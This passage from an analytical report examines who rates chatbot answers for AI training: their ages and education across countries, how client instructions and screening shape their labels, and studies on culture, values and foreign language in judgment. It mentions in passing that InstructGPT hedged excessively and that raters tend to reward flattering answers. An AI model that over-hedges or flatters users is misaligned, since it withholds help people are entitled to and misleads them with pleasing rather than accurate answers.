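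An employer can lose its client, too. When Meta ended its contract with the outsourcing firm Sama in Nairobi, more than 1,000 Kenyans lost their jobs. Nine in ten WageIndicator respondents said they were concerned about their future. Many would probably have been less worried a year earlier, so this figure is better evidence of how quickly the work can disappear than of how Kenyan raters normally feel.

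### Missing figures for India and the Philippines

India and the Philippines are among the largest sources of offshore annotation, but neither has a survey of raters' ages and schooling comparable to those from Latin America or Egypt. The news site Context reports an estimate of 50,000 Indian freelancers on platforms and another 20,000 people working full time for outsourcing firms. Beyond such totals, the workers are "statistically invisible", according to the Indian news site The Wire. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Sambasivan and Prabhat (2022) interviewed 25 Indian annotators about their work. The interviews are useful for understanding the job, but 25 people are far too few to profile the workforce.

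In *Profiling Platform Workers in the Philippines*, Jandoc, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found that platform workers were disproportionately young, urban and highly educated. They used a nationally representative survey from 2025, the only random sample among the offshore surveys, and their findings agree with the rest. But the survey covers delivery riders, drivers and online sellers as well as people who label data. Earlier research they review describes Filipino online freelancers as young, fairly well educated, urban and proficient in English, often with experience in call centers or similar outsourced work.

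Filipino and Indian raters probably resemble those elsewhere, but the lack of data on them matters to a critic who wants to say how narrow the group is. An unusually rural or middle-aged workforce in either country would change the overall picture considerably.

### Raters in Europe and the United States

If the job itself selects young graduates, it should also select them in rich countries. Miceli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024), in *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 577 workers in nine European countries through Prolific, a platform that offers paid online studies and tasks. Their median age was 27 and about 77% had completed some form of higher education, much like the offshore samples. More than a third were students, which helps explain their youth, and fewer than one in five relied on platforms as their main source of income.

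French workers on a Paris-based platform were older. Casilli and colleagues surveyed 909 of them in 2018. Almost two thirds were between 25 and 44, and about two in five had university degrees. Most were women, often with children, and most used the work to supplement other income.

*The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), the largest US survey, comes from Scale AI, which has an interest in the results. It covers 914 people who work through Outlier, the company's platform for training AI models. Of these, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, a higher share than in any of the offshore surveys. But they weren't especially young, with only 31% under 35 and a median age between 35 and 44.

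This supports the filter argument on education and weakens it on age. Well-educated people do this work in Antananarivo, Lisbon and Chicago alike, so moving it abroad cannot be the main reason that raters have degrees. The causes may still differ. Scale AI attributes its American workers' high education to difficult technical tasks that need subject expertise, whereas the World Bank attributed microworkers' high education to awareness of the platforms. Workers' ages vary more with the platform and the country, and the offshore pools are clearly younger than the American one.

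American data workers also report financial trouble. In a survey of 160 of them by the CWA, a labor union, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and 25% relied on public assistance. Scale AI's respondents seem more comfortable, with nearly half saving some of their earnings, but 87% also used the money for living costs or other recurring expenses. A union has reason to emphasize hardship and a platform owner has reason to play it down, and the two surveys reached different workers. Neither survey suggests that hiring raters in the United States guarantees that they have secure incomes.

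### How far raters differ from their compatriots

A representation ratio divides a group's share of Outlier's respondents by its share of the American workforce, so 1 means proportionate. In the workforce, 42% of people have at least a bachelor's degree, according to the official figures that Scale AI cites. The share among Outlier's respondents is 84%, a ratio of 2.0. People under about 45 make up 65% of respondents and 57% of the workforce, a ratio of 1.1. Outlier's workers are close to proportionate on age, at least by this crude division, but far from it on schooling.

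In Europe, 38% of adults aged 25 to 64 have completed higher education, so the ratio for the Prolific workers is also about 2.0. Younger adults tend to have more schooling. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that extends beyond Europe, the share among people aged 25 to 34 is 47%, which would lower the ratio to 1.6. The workers' youth probably explains some of the education skew, but much of it remains.

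Raymond and colleagues put the share of Egyptian data workers aged 18 to 34 at 74%. How overrepresented that age group is depends on the share of all adults it is assumed to make up. If that share is 45%, which is roughly right for Egypt, the ratio of the two shares is 1.6. In a country where only 30% of adults were that young, the same workforce would have a ratio of 2.5. A pool of young raters is therefore a less distorted sample of Egypt than it would be of Italy.

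The youth of the population only partly explains why these workers are young. *Working Without Borders* compares online gig workers with informal workers in South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, and the Middle East and North Africa. Depending on the region, 40% to 51% of the gig workers were 15 to 24 years old, compared with 14% to 21% of the informal workers. Within each region, gig workers were two to four times as likely as informal workers to be in that age group.

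An offshore pool can differ from its own country most in schooling. Among Egyptian data workers, 70% have degrees, which is 3.5 times the share among all Egyptian adults if one adult in five has a degree, and 7 times if one in ten does. Both ratios are far above the American 2.0, but the comparison is partly unfair because the same percentage of graduate raters produces a higher ratio where degrees are rarer. In the United States, the ratio could not exceed 2.4 even if every rater had a degree.

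People without degrees make up 16% of Outlier's respondents and 58% of the American workforce, a ratio of about 0.3. In Egypt they make up 30% of data workers and, assuming one adult in five is a graduate, 80% of adults, a ratio of about 0.4. By this measure the Egyptian pool is slightly less skewed than the American one. But people without degrees are a much larger share of Egypt's population, so more of the country relies on a small minority of raters to represent it.

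A developer that moves its rating from Americans on Outlier to Egyptians on Microworkers would get raters who are younger, have lower incomes and are much more likely to be men, but most would still be graduates. The new pool is narrow, as critics say, but the old one was at least as narrow in education.

Hiring in several countries at once would offset skews that run in opposite directions, but not those the countries share. An equal mix of the Brazilian and Egyptian respondents would be 44% women, because Brazil's surplus of women offsets Egypt's surplus of men. But about 57% of the mixed pool would have degrees and more than 70% would be under 35. Adding more countries with the same skew toward young graduates would not correct it.

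## The case that raters' own values hardly enter

Supporters of offshore annotation and critics who call its workforce narrow both assume that a rater who picks answer A over answer B likes A better. People who hold the third view doubt this, because the client decides which answers count as correct and raters want to keep the job. A Kenyan and a Canadian with the same instructions are then both guessing what the same client wants, and the better they guess, the less their own opinions matter.

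*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, provide evidence about facts or about what a community finds acceptable, or have some authority over the model because they represent the public. A developer that wants only an extension of its own judgment should hire people who reproduce its choices, and it can overrule them whenever they don't. Coyne calls concerns about diversity "misplaced" in this case, and one would expect the pool to resemble the developer's staff. Coyne doesn't recommend this role for every task, but classes InstructGPT as an example of it.

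This classification describes what OpenAI wanted from its contractors. Whether raters set their own views aside depends on how developers and outsourcing firms hire, instruct, test and correct them.

### Hiring people who agree

To choose labelers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers first marked which prompts and answers in a set could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political ones. They then had candidates label the same material and measured how often the labels matched their own. They also compared their rankings of model answers by overall quality with the candidates' rankings. Candidates wrote replies to a few sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored the replies from 1 to 7. Ouyang and colleagues report cutoffs of 75% agreement on the labeling tests and a score of 6 on the written replies, but these were soft because the researchers made the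 final selection subjectively after considering all the results.

An agreement rate of 75% is a demanding standard, since researchers in OpenAI's earlier summarization project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. If the tasks were similarly hard, a successful InstructGPT candidate agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

The screening may have changed the pool less than this suggests, though. OpenAI hired a separate, unscreened group from the same vendors and used their judgments only to evaluate the finished models. These contractors agreed with one another 77% of the time, versus 73% for the screened group, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often. If screening had removed many people with unusual opinions, the unscreened group should have agreed less. The comparison isn't conclusive, because people can agree with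 one another and still disagree with the researchers, and the unscreened group may have judged easier pairs.

Indian annotation companies select annotators less directly. For Ding Wang's study, Wang, Sambasivan and Prabhat interviewed the 25 annotators, 10 industry experts and 12 practitioners, mostly engineers who use labeled data. Every annotator had a degree, almost always in engineering or technology, because employers required one. Many had to pass a coding test, although none of the 25 ever needed to code at work. Some applicants also labeled examples to show that they could interpret and carry out a client's requirements. This kind of hiring favors people who are good at following a specification, even though nobody asked applicants about their opinions.

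### Instructions that change the right answer

While OpenAI was collecting training data, it told contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock, and one answer explains how while the other declines. The same contractor would tend to choose the explanation under the training rule but might choose the refusal under the evaluation rule, even if their own values hadn't changed.

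This reversal is the InstructGPT paper's best evidence that raters' own values hardly enter, since OpenAI expected the same people to choose differently when told to. But Ouyang and colleagues don't report how contractors rated the same answers under both rules, and they call for more study of how instructions affect labels.

The evaluation instructions also let contractors favor a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes areas such as medical advice or loan applications. If two answers were harmful in different ways, contractors had to ask which was more likely to hurt the end user, and mark a tie if the task didn't make this clear.

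OpenAI also replaced a broad question with narrower ones. Contractors at first recorded whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped this because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. Contractors instead recorded specifics, such as whether an answer contained violent or sexual content or denigrated a protected class. "Protected class" is a term from American discrimination law, and a Bangladeshi contractor had to apply it whatever idea of harm they may have had themselves.

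Commercial contracts involve similar control. According to Lambert, buyers and vendors agree on detailed documents that set out priorities and corner cases. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and buyers expect to discard more of the early data than the later data because of quality problems. If some of those problems are differences of opinion, calibration removes those differences too.

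### Tests with known answers

Clients can also check raters' work against gold-standard labels, which the clients have already assigned to some items. Coyne sees this as a clear sign that a developer wants raters to extend its own judgment, at least when its designers supplied the labels.

A low score on such a test can reflect carelessness, disagreement with the client, or both. Suppose the test has 100 items, 30 of which depend on values, and a pass mark of 75. A careful applicant who disagrees with the client about values might match the client on 63 of the 70 other items but only 10 of the 30 values items, and fail with 73. A less careful applicant who shares the client's values might match on 56 of the 70 and 24 of the 30, and pass with 80. The client would keep the less careful applicant and believe it had protected quality.

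If only 8 of the 100 items depended on values, the same careful applicant would score about 86 and pass comfortably. A test therefore filters applicants strongly by opinion only when a large part of it concerns those opinions. OpenAI's test of sensitive speech was entirely about a subject on which cultures differ, but a candidate could still do well by recognizing what might upset other people, whether or not it upset the candidate.

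### Review and the client's last word

After a rater submits a label, someone else may change it. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), an ethnographic study of two Indian annotation centers, describes projects in which senior annotators checked the quality of entry-level staff's work. Some projects involved hundreds of annotators and more than 50,000 annotations a day. The client couldn't look at every annotation, so the supervisors had to know what the client wanted.

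The most detailed evidence on how this works comes from Miceli, Schuessler and Yang's *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020). They spent several weeks in 2019 observing image annotation at a company in Buenos Aires that employed about 200 people, mainly from very poor neighborhoods, and at a smaller one in Sofia that worked with refugees and migrants from the Middle East. They conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers at larger companies in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff at a computer vision company in Berlin.

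Annotators in Buenos Aires took questions to a reviewer, who could pass them to a team leader, then to quality assurance staff and finally to the client. A reviewer called Elisabeth remembered being certain how to read a client's instructions until the client rejected the team's work. She concluded that she had been wrong, rather than that she and the client disagreed. People at the companies essentially told the researchers that quality meant doing what the client expects.

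A prospective client asked a team in Buenos Aires to count the vehicles entering a gas station and left them to choose the categories. The annotators began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then wondered whether an SUV was a car. They found the freedom uncomfortable, and a quality analyst said they were trying to guess what the client would value most. This is stronger evidence for the third view than obedience to written rules is, because the team looked for the client's opinion even when the client hadn't given one. But few people have strong feelings about how to classify an SUV, and the same annotators might have been less willing to defer to a client on blasphemy or abortion.

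### Categories from elsewhere

The Sofia company had a more sensitive project, sorting faces in photographs for a facial recognition model. The client's email listed two sexes, several age groups and seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. Almost all the workers were refugees from the Middle East, but the list had no category for Middle Eastern people. Yet Ali, who managed the project, thought the work was easy and remembered no questions from the annotators. The company's founder told the researchers that when in doubt, the company usually obeyed the client.

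Miceli and colleagues argue that annotators come to see a client's categories as natural, and that even those who object accept that whoever pays may decide. They also found that the labels mostly matched what annotators already thought. If so, the client often had no disagreement to suppress, and when client and annotator agree, an observer can't tell from the label whose judgment produced it. The client chose the seven ethnicities, but the annotators still had to decide which faces looked Latino, and people raised in Syria and Bolivia might decide differently.

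Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, extend this argument to the whole industry. They contend that clients use instructions to impose social categories from WEIRD countries on annotators who mostly live elsewhere. A small number of people at large technology companies and leading institutions usually decide which labels are correct, and annotators seldom have a way to challenge those decisions. The paper is social theory and history, without new fieldwork. It shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because it relies partly on the Buenos Aires, Sofia and Indian studies, and Wang also worked on the Indian interviews. Smart and colleagues don't accept the strongest form of the third view, since they think any explanation of how these systems behave must include annotators' identities and social positions.

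OpenAI's contractors could raise questions in a shared chat room. The Sofia company ran a similar channel for one of its projects. These channels let raters question an instruction, but they also spread the client's answer to everyone else.

The fieldwork is limited evidence about chatbots. Miceli and colleagues chose companies with traditional hierarchies because they expected decisions there to be traceable, so they were likely to find instructions coming from above. The Indian annotators worked mainly on images and video for the car industry. Both studies show thoroughly how companies make labels uniform, but neither includes observations of anyone comparing two answers to a moral question.

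### Labor without a say

*The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (2021) similarly argues that companies can include people from poorer countries as labelers without giving them the power to decide what to build or whom it should serve. Labelers often don't know how a client will use their work. One of them, Ali, managed a project in Sofia on pictures of damaged cars without knowing what the pictures were for, and told the researchers that he didn't ask.

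The paper calls for redistributing power by training labelers to move into model development and putting local people in senior management. It cites a count of 62 AI labs belonging to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Although 68% of the labs were outside the United States, 68% of the staff were inside it. Four labs were in Africa and none were in South America. These figures are several years old, but they suggest that few of the people in a position to write instructions lived where many of the raters do.

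Raters who have no say over a system's aims can still influence its labels. A contractor in Manila who can't decide whether OpenAI should build a chatbot may still choose the preferred answer in thousands of comparisons. The argument therefore doesn't show that raters' values are missing from the data. It is most useful against a developer that describes hiring raters abroad as a form of participation.

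### What instructions leave to judgment

Instructions don't cover every case, and the gaps are often where values matter most. OpenAI ended its instructions by admitting that the trade-offs could be difficult and telling contractors to use their "best judgment". For borderline cases, it told them to ask which answer they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task. The answer depends on the contractor's own preferences, and a 25-year-old in Dhaka may honestly answer differently from a researcher in San Francisco.

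Coyne places InstructGPT under extension, but thinks the usual principles for raters are too vague to convey much of the designers' preferences. An instruction to avoid harm, for example, leaves open what harm is. Raters asked to make sure answers are helpful, truthful and harmless could apply company policy, community standards or personal conviction, and Coyne expects the data to reflect a mixture of all three. Yet all 19 contractors who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. They may have understood the task, or each may have settled on one interpretation without noticing that there were others.

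Some developers have deliberately left the interpretation to raters. In the 2022 work on Claude's predecessors, Anthropic mostly let its largely American crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It didn't filter them by agreement, though it banned a few for very poor work. OpenAI, which had many more contractors from Asia, screened for agreement with its researchers. Two projects are too few to establish a pattern, but they give us reason not to assume that offshore raters have had as much freedom as American ones.

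Raters also have preferences that, according to Lambert, buyers often don't think to cover in their criteria, such as a tendency to favor answers that flatter the user. A rater's sense of what sounds polite, or of how much deference a doctor deserves, could enter the data in the same way.

The contractors' 73% agreement rate doesn't show how much their own values affect their choices. If everyone was aiming at the same answer and each person independently chose it 84% of the time, two contractors would agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), and all the disagreement would be error. They would also agree 73% of the time if the instructions completely settled 46% of comparisons and contractors split evenly over the rest, perhaps because of their values. The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes.

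### If the view is right

If raters faithfully apply a client's rules, their nationality matters much less than both supporters and critics of offshore annotation think. Raters in every country would favor the same answers, so changing the mix of countries would not change the reward model, while rewriting the instructions could reverse which answer it scores higher. Age, education and income would matter little for the same reason, except where they help raters understand what the client wants.

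If raters' own values hardly enter, the people who write the instructions, label the test items and answer questions in the chat room would matter more than the raters. Ouyang and colleagues suspect, for instance, that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what the model knows. A developer that wanted Kenyan judgments in its model would do better to have Kenyans write the rules than to hire more Kenyans to apply them. The instructions would also be more informative than a table of raters' nationalities. OpenAI now publishes a Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, but Lambert points out that outsiders don't know how it translates into data collection.

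A weaker version of the view is easier to defend. Suppose instructions settle 90 of every 100 comparisons, and raters follow their own values on the other 10, where 70% of one country's raters and 30% of another's choose response A. Replacing the first country's raters with the second's would shift a net 4 judgments in 100 away from A, so one could fairly say that raters' values hardly enter the dataset. But all 4 would concern contested questions, and the majority on those questions would have reversed. In the InstructGPT data, contractors marked about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content. Values could therefore have little effect on the data as a whole and still determine how a chatbot answers the questions people argue about, provided that raters with the same instructions disagree along national or social lines.

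## Whether country or social position better predicts how people judge

Suppose an AI developer replaces its American raters with graduates in Nairobi. Supporters of offshore annotation compare the graduates' judgments with the Americans', while critics compare them with those of other Kenyans. Both differences can be large. In an invented example, 90% of Kenyan adults, 70% of Nairobi graduates and 30% of American raters find a joke about religion unacceptable. Hiring the graduates moves the pool 40 points toward Kenyan opinion but leaves it 20 points short. If only 35% of the graduates objected to the joke, hiring them would move the pool just 5 points.

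Researchers have measured the gap between countries much more often than the gap between graduates and their compatriots.

### Offensive comments in 21 countries

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest experiments, run mainly by Google researchers with 4,309 participants in 21 countries. Each participant rated the offensiveness of 40 English social media comments on a five-point scale. All participants reported strong English, because the researchers wanted to imitate ordinary annotation work.

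The average rating, on a scale starting at 0, was 1.19 in Egypt, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates combined, and 1.13 in Latin America. It was 0.80 both in Australia and New Zealand and in the group of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. The researchers sorted the countries into eight regions, and 25 of the 28 pairs of regions differed by more than chance would explain. The differences remained when they took age, gender or socioeconomic status into account. However, Ghana and Nigeria did not differ clearly from India and Singapore, so a developer that already had Indian raters might gain little on this measure by adding Nigerian ones.

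Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. Most of the rest presumably came from the comments themselves. Country and region therefore account for about 8% of the lasting differences between people (3.6 out of 43.1). Suppose one country is a standard deviation more severe than the average country and another is a standard deviation more lenient. If people's tendencies follow a bell curve, a random person from the severe country will still be more lenient than a random person from the lenient country about a third of the time.

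Country matters more when a model learns from many raters, because personal quirks tend to cancel out in a large group while tendencies that most people in a country share remain. On these figures, a developer needs about 11 raters per country before national differences affect the averages as much as the luck of whom it hired. With four raters, the number of Filipinos who answered OpenAI's survey, luck contributes nearly three times as much variance as nationality.

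Small national panels are still common. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, relied on three nationals of each country. According to its documentation, disagreements in panels this small can't be linked to particular demographic traits.

### Severe raters can prefer the same answer

National averages of this kind may not matter for preference learning, which depends only on how raters compare two answers. If Egyptians rated every chatbot answer 0.4 points more offensive than Australians did, raters in both countries would still prefer the same answer in each pair. How harshly raters judge overall does matter when they label single items as safe or unsafe, but it won't change their comparisons unless countries differ more on some items than on others.

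In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched existing datasets for culturally sensitive items. They divided countries into four groups using two dimensions from the long-running World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one group would probably consider it unsafe.

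About 10% of items met this definition in most of the datasets. One comment asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to wise up. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. Another comment congratulated Uganda on resisting homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it harmful, compared with one of five from secular countries with survival values.

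The 10% figure is rough because some groups cast only three votes on an item, so chance must have produced some of the disagreement. Under a stricter threshold, the share fell to about 3%. The disagreement also ran in both directions, so one part of the world wasn't simply more sensitive. In the data from Davani and colleagues' experiment, 289 comments drew objections only from countries with traditional and survival values, and 126 only from secular, self-expressive countries.

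Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict each group's verdict. On the dataset covering all four groups, the models did not consistently beat simply labeling everything unsafe. The four models tested were all small or inexpensive, and stronger ones may do better, but the result gives developers some reason to ask people rather than have a model imitate them.

### Culture compared with age, gender and ethnicity

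A fairer test of the critics' view compares culture with other traits in the same data. Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported raters' demographics as well as where they came from. In their statistical model, each rater has a tendency toward severe or lenient ratings. They measured how much the unexplained variation in these tendencies fell when they added either demographics or the rater's cultural zone, a set of countries with similar values and history.

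| What people rated | Raters | Reduction from age, gender and ethnicity | Reduction from cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated images | 636 | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Stereotypes in generated images | 379 | 4.4% (not significant) | 18.4% |
| Chatbot conversations, many countries | about 1,300 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Chatbot conversations, US and India | 119 | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Hate speech | 505 | 10.5% (not significant) | 1.7% (not significant) |
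| Offensive comments (Davani and colleagues) | about 4,300 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Toxic comments, five countries | about 1,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% (not significant) |
| Severity of harmful topics, eight countries | about 1,400 | 1.6% | 3.3% |

Demographics and culture each reduced the variation by about 5% on average. But the average for culture depends heavily on the study of stereotypes in images, where raters from each culture judged a separate set of images, so it is hard to tell whether the raters differed or the images did. Without that study, the average for culture falls to about 3%.

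The demographic average is also hard to interpret because ethnicity overlaps with country. Most people who describe themselves as South Asian in a study of Americans and Indians will be in India, so part of the apparent effect of ethnicity may be an effect of culture. Davani and colleagues' data avoid this problem because they don't include ethnicity. In those data, accounting for age and gender reduced the variation by less than 1%, while accounting for cultural zone reduced it by about 5%. For offensive comments, at least, using only young raters seems to distort the judgments less than using raters from only one part of the world.

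Age, gender and ethnicity explained about 5% of the variation between raters. People who match on all three would therefore disagree almost as much as a mixed group would. This gives us less reason to expect a narrow range of judgments from a demographically narrow workforce, although its average judgment could still be unusual.

Five of the eight datasets recorded education, but Saakyan and colleagues did not include it in their model. The comparison therefore leaves out the trait that most clearly separates offshore raters from their compatriots.

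### Schooling

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) does report results by education. The team put 600 statements online and invited volunteers to judge whether the actions described in half of them were socially acceptable and whether the other half were hate speech. In return, the volunteers saw how their answers compared with those of AI systems and of people like themselves. The team collected 16,299 annotations from 1,096 people in 87 countries, then correlated each group's average answers with existing datasets and models.

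The datasets and models were generally closest to young, college-educated people from English-speaking countries. On social acceptability, GPT-4's answers had a correlation of 0.74 with those of people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, compared with 0.47 for both Latin America and a group of African and Islamic countries. The gap by education was smaller, with correlations of 0.69 for college-educated people and 0.59 for those who had not reached high school. More schooling did not always mean closer agreement, since the correlation for people with PhDs was 0.61.

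Much of the gap between countries could come from the number of volunteers. English-speaking countries supplied about 28 ratings per statement on this task, and Latin America supplied about one. An average of 28 ratings is much less noisy than a single rating, so it correlates more strongly with other measures. If half the variation in a single rating is noise, a true correlation of 0.75 would appear as 0.74 with 28 ratings and about 0.53 with one. Noise doesn't explain the whole gap, because a group including China and Japan matched the English-speaking countries' 0.74 with fewer than two ratings per statement.

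If the pattern is real, it gives critics a more specific argument. Models already agree most with young, educated English speakers, so hiring more of them in other countries may change a model less than hiring people there who are older, less educated or don't speak English. But Santy and colleagues looked at country, age and education one at a time, so their results don't show how closely models agree with a young graduate in Lagos.

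The effect of schooling is easier to see within a single country. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) recruited 1,484 Americans, matched to the US population by sex, age and race, for four tasks. Among the 262 who rated how offensive comments were, education made no clear difference. Among the 506 who rated how polite work emails were, those with a college or graduate degree scored them about 0.14 points lower on a five-point scale than those who had finished only high school. People with graduate degrees also did somewhat better on a reading test.

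Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalyzed the offensiveness ratings with a separate baseline for each participant and found that all the significant demographic effects disappeared, including those of age and race. Pei and Jurgens's model had allowed for differences between comments but not between people. Because each participant rated 50 comments, one unusually severe participant could count as 50 pieces of evidence about a whole group.

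The estimates hardly changed. Black participants still rated comments about 0.19 points more offensive than Asian participants did, but the standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16, which makes the difference compatible with zero. The reanalysis therefore shows that 262 people were too few to tell whether such effects exist. The finding on politeness may be more reliable. If its standard errors grew by the same factor, the effect of a college degree would still be about 2.6 standard errors from zero, though the effect of a graduate degree would be doubtful.

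Another set of ratings suggests that region matters more than the level of a degree. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analyzed labels of sexist tweets and found no significant difference between people with bachelor's and master's degrees. Raters from Africa, however, were much less likely to label a tweet sexist, with odds 6% of the comparison group's. An effect that extreme needs confirmation in another sample. The degree comparison also doesn't cover people without degrees, who are missing from offshore pools.

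### Moral outlook

Researchers have repeatedly tried to predict individual ratings from demographic categories, mostly with little success. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education together explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. In a 2023 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, models that grouped raters by a single trait did no better than models with randomly shuffled groups.

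*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) disputes the conclusion that demographics don't matter, reporting that combinations of traits contribute substantially where single traits do not. Maurer and colleagues also found that traits work in combination. In one hate speech dataset, ratings fell with age among conservatives and rose with age among liberals, so age had no consistent effect overall. In Davani and colleagues' data, age and self-rated social status had different effects among Egyptians than among Americans. If that is typical, the effect of social position depends on the country.

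People's moral values predict their ratings more consistently. Davani and colleagues surveyed participants on six kinds of moral concern, including care, the wish to protect others from emotional and physical harm. Participants rated comments 0.14 points more offensive for each point they scored above their country's average on care. The care scale runs from 1 to 5, so two people from the same country at opposite ends would differ by about 0.56 points, more than the 0.39-point gap between the most and least easily offended regions. When Maurer and colleagues split the participants into random halves, care was the only personal characteristic that by itself predicted ratings in both. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) likewise reports that demographics matter less than attitudes directly related to the task.

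Davani and colleagues conclude that personal values matter more than national norms. They have strong evidence that personal values matter, but less decisive evidence that national norms matter less. The estimated effect of a country's average care score was 0.27, almost twice the effect of a person's own score, but with only 21 countries the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant.

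Neither a person's nationality nor their degree is a good guide to how they will judge a joke. Supporters of offshore annotation can expect a range of moral outlooks even among young graduates, though critics can point out that nobody hires raters for that range.

### The same kind of person in every country

Psychologists faced a similar problem earlier, when critics complained that the field relied on Western students. Researchers responded by adding countries. But students and city dwellers are the easiest people to recruit in most places, so a study of many countries can still cover a narrow part of each. Comparing students in Seoul and Chicago helps isolate the effect of country because the two groups have similar ages and schooling, but it can't show how either group differs from farmers.

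The rating experiments have this limitation too. Davani and colleagues recruited fluent English speakers through one online platform, and about three quarters of their Ghanaians were 30 or younger. Their experiment is better evidence about offshore annotation than it would be with a cross-section of each country, because the participants resembled the people developers hire. They still differed by country, which is evidence that young, online English speakers don't all judge alike. The experiment does not test whether the participants judge as their compatriots do.

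Measures of cultural distance can in principle compare both countries and social groups within a country. One of them, the fixation index, comes from population genetics, and researchers have applied it to answers from the World Values Survey. It divides the variation between two groups by the total variation, so 0 means the groups answer alike. The groups can be Kenya and the United States, or graduates and non-graduates within Kenya. The World Values Survey and Afrobarometer, which covers African countries, both interview people well outside the annotation workforce, though they ask about attitudes rather than chatbot answers.

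Davani and colleagues compared their results with a published score of each country's cultural similarity to the United States. People in more similar countries tended to report less offense, but the relationship was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded China, whose participants gave unusually low ratings. This is suggestive, but excluding the country that fits a pattern least, from a set of 21, can easily make the pattern look stronger than it is.

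### Judging in a second language

Raters who work in English may not judge as they would in their first language. The best-known evidence comes from a moral dilemma in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, gave this dilemma to 317 people in the United States, South Korea, France and Israel, randomly assigning them to read it in their native language or a foreign one. Of those who read it in their native language, 20% said they would push the man, compared with 33% of those who read it in a foreign language.

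A second experiment with 725 native speakers of Spanish or English produced a bigger difference, 18% against 44%. The effect appeared whichever of the two languages was foreign, so the culture associated with a language doesn't explain it. When participants could instead save the five by pulling a switch that sent the train toward one man, about 80% would do so in either language. If people had been answering more randomly in a foreign language, the foreign-language figure should have been closer to 50%.

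Later research suggests a smaller and less general effect. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined results from 9,672 people and found an average difference of 0.23 standard deviations. For dilemmas that involve directly harming someone, the difference was 0.32, roughly equal to a rise from 20% to 31%. They found no reliable effect for less direct dilemmas or everyday moral judgments. *Beyond Trolleyology* cites another meta-analysis in which the effect appeared only for dilemmas with direct contact and was still below the usual threshold for a small effect.

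Researchers disagree about whether fluency removes the foreign-language effect. Costa and colleagues found that using a foreign language increased choices to sacrifice the man by 32 points among less proficient speakers and 20 points among more proficient ones. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 57 experiments and found a fairly consistent effect on direct-harm dilemmas among people with intermediate skills, but mixed results among fluent speakers. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022), a meta-analysis, links higher proficiency to fewer choices to sacrifice the man. But *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) found that the effect depended on how similar the two languages were, not on proficiency. *Meanness trumps language* reports no effect among people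 who had been highly proficient in both languages from an early age.

If fluency does matter, the effect should be weaker for a Kenyan or Indian who went to school in English than for a Venezuelan who learned it later. For most chatbot answers, the effect is probably small for both, because rating an answer is more like making an everyday moral judgment than deciding whether to push a man off a bridge to save others.

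Why the effect occurs could matter more to offshore annotation than how large it is. Costa and colleagues think a foreign language weakens emotional reactions. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found weaker emotions in both versions of the train dilemma, although only the footbridge answers changed. They propose that a foreign language reduces people's access to social and moral norms. If they are right, a developer that hires abroad for local knowledge loses some of it by collecting comparisons in English.

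Studies of less dramatic questions partly support this concern. *The effects of language use on responses in English/East Asian bilingual individuals* combined 63 samples of people who completed culturally relevant tasks in English or an East Asian language. Responses in the two languages differed by 0.27 standard deviations on average. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* found that people were less confident about moral decisions in a foreign language. An unsure rater might rely more on the client's instructions, though the experiment didn't involve rating for a client.

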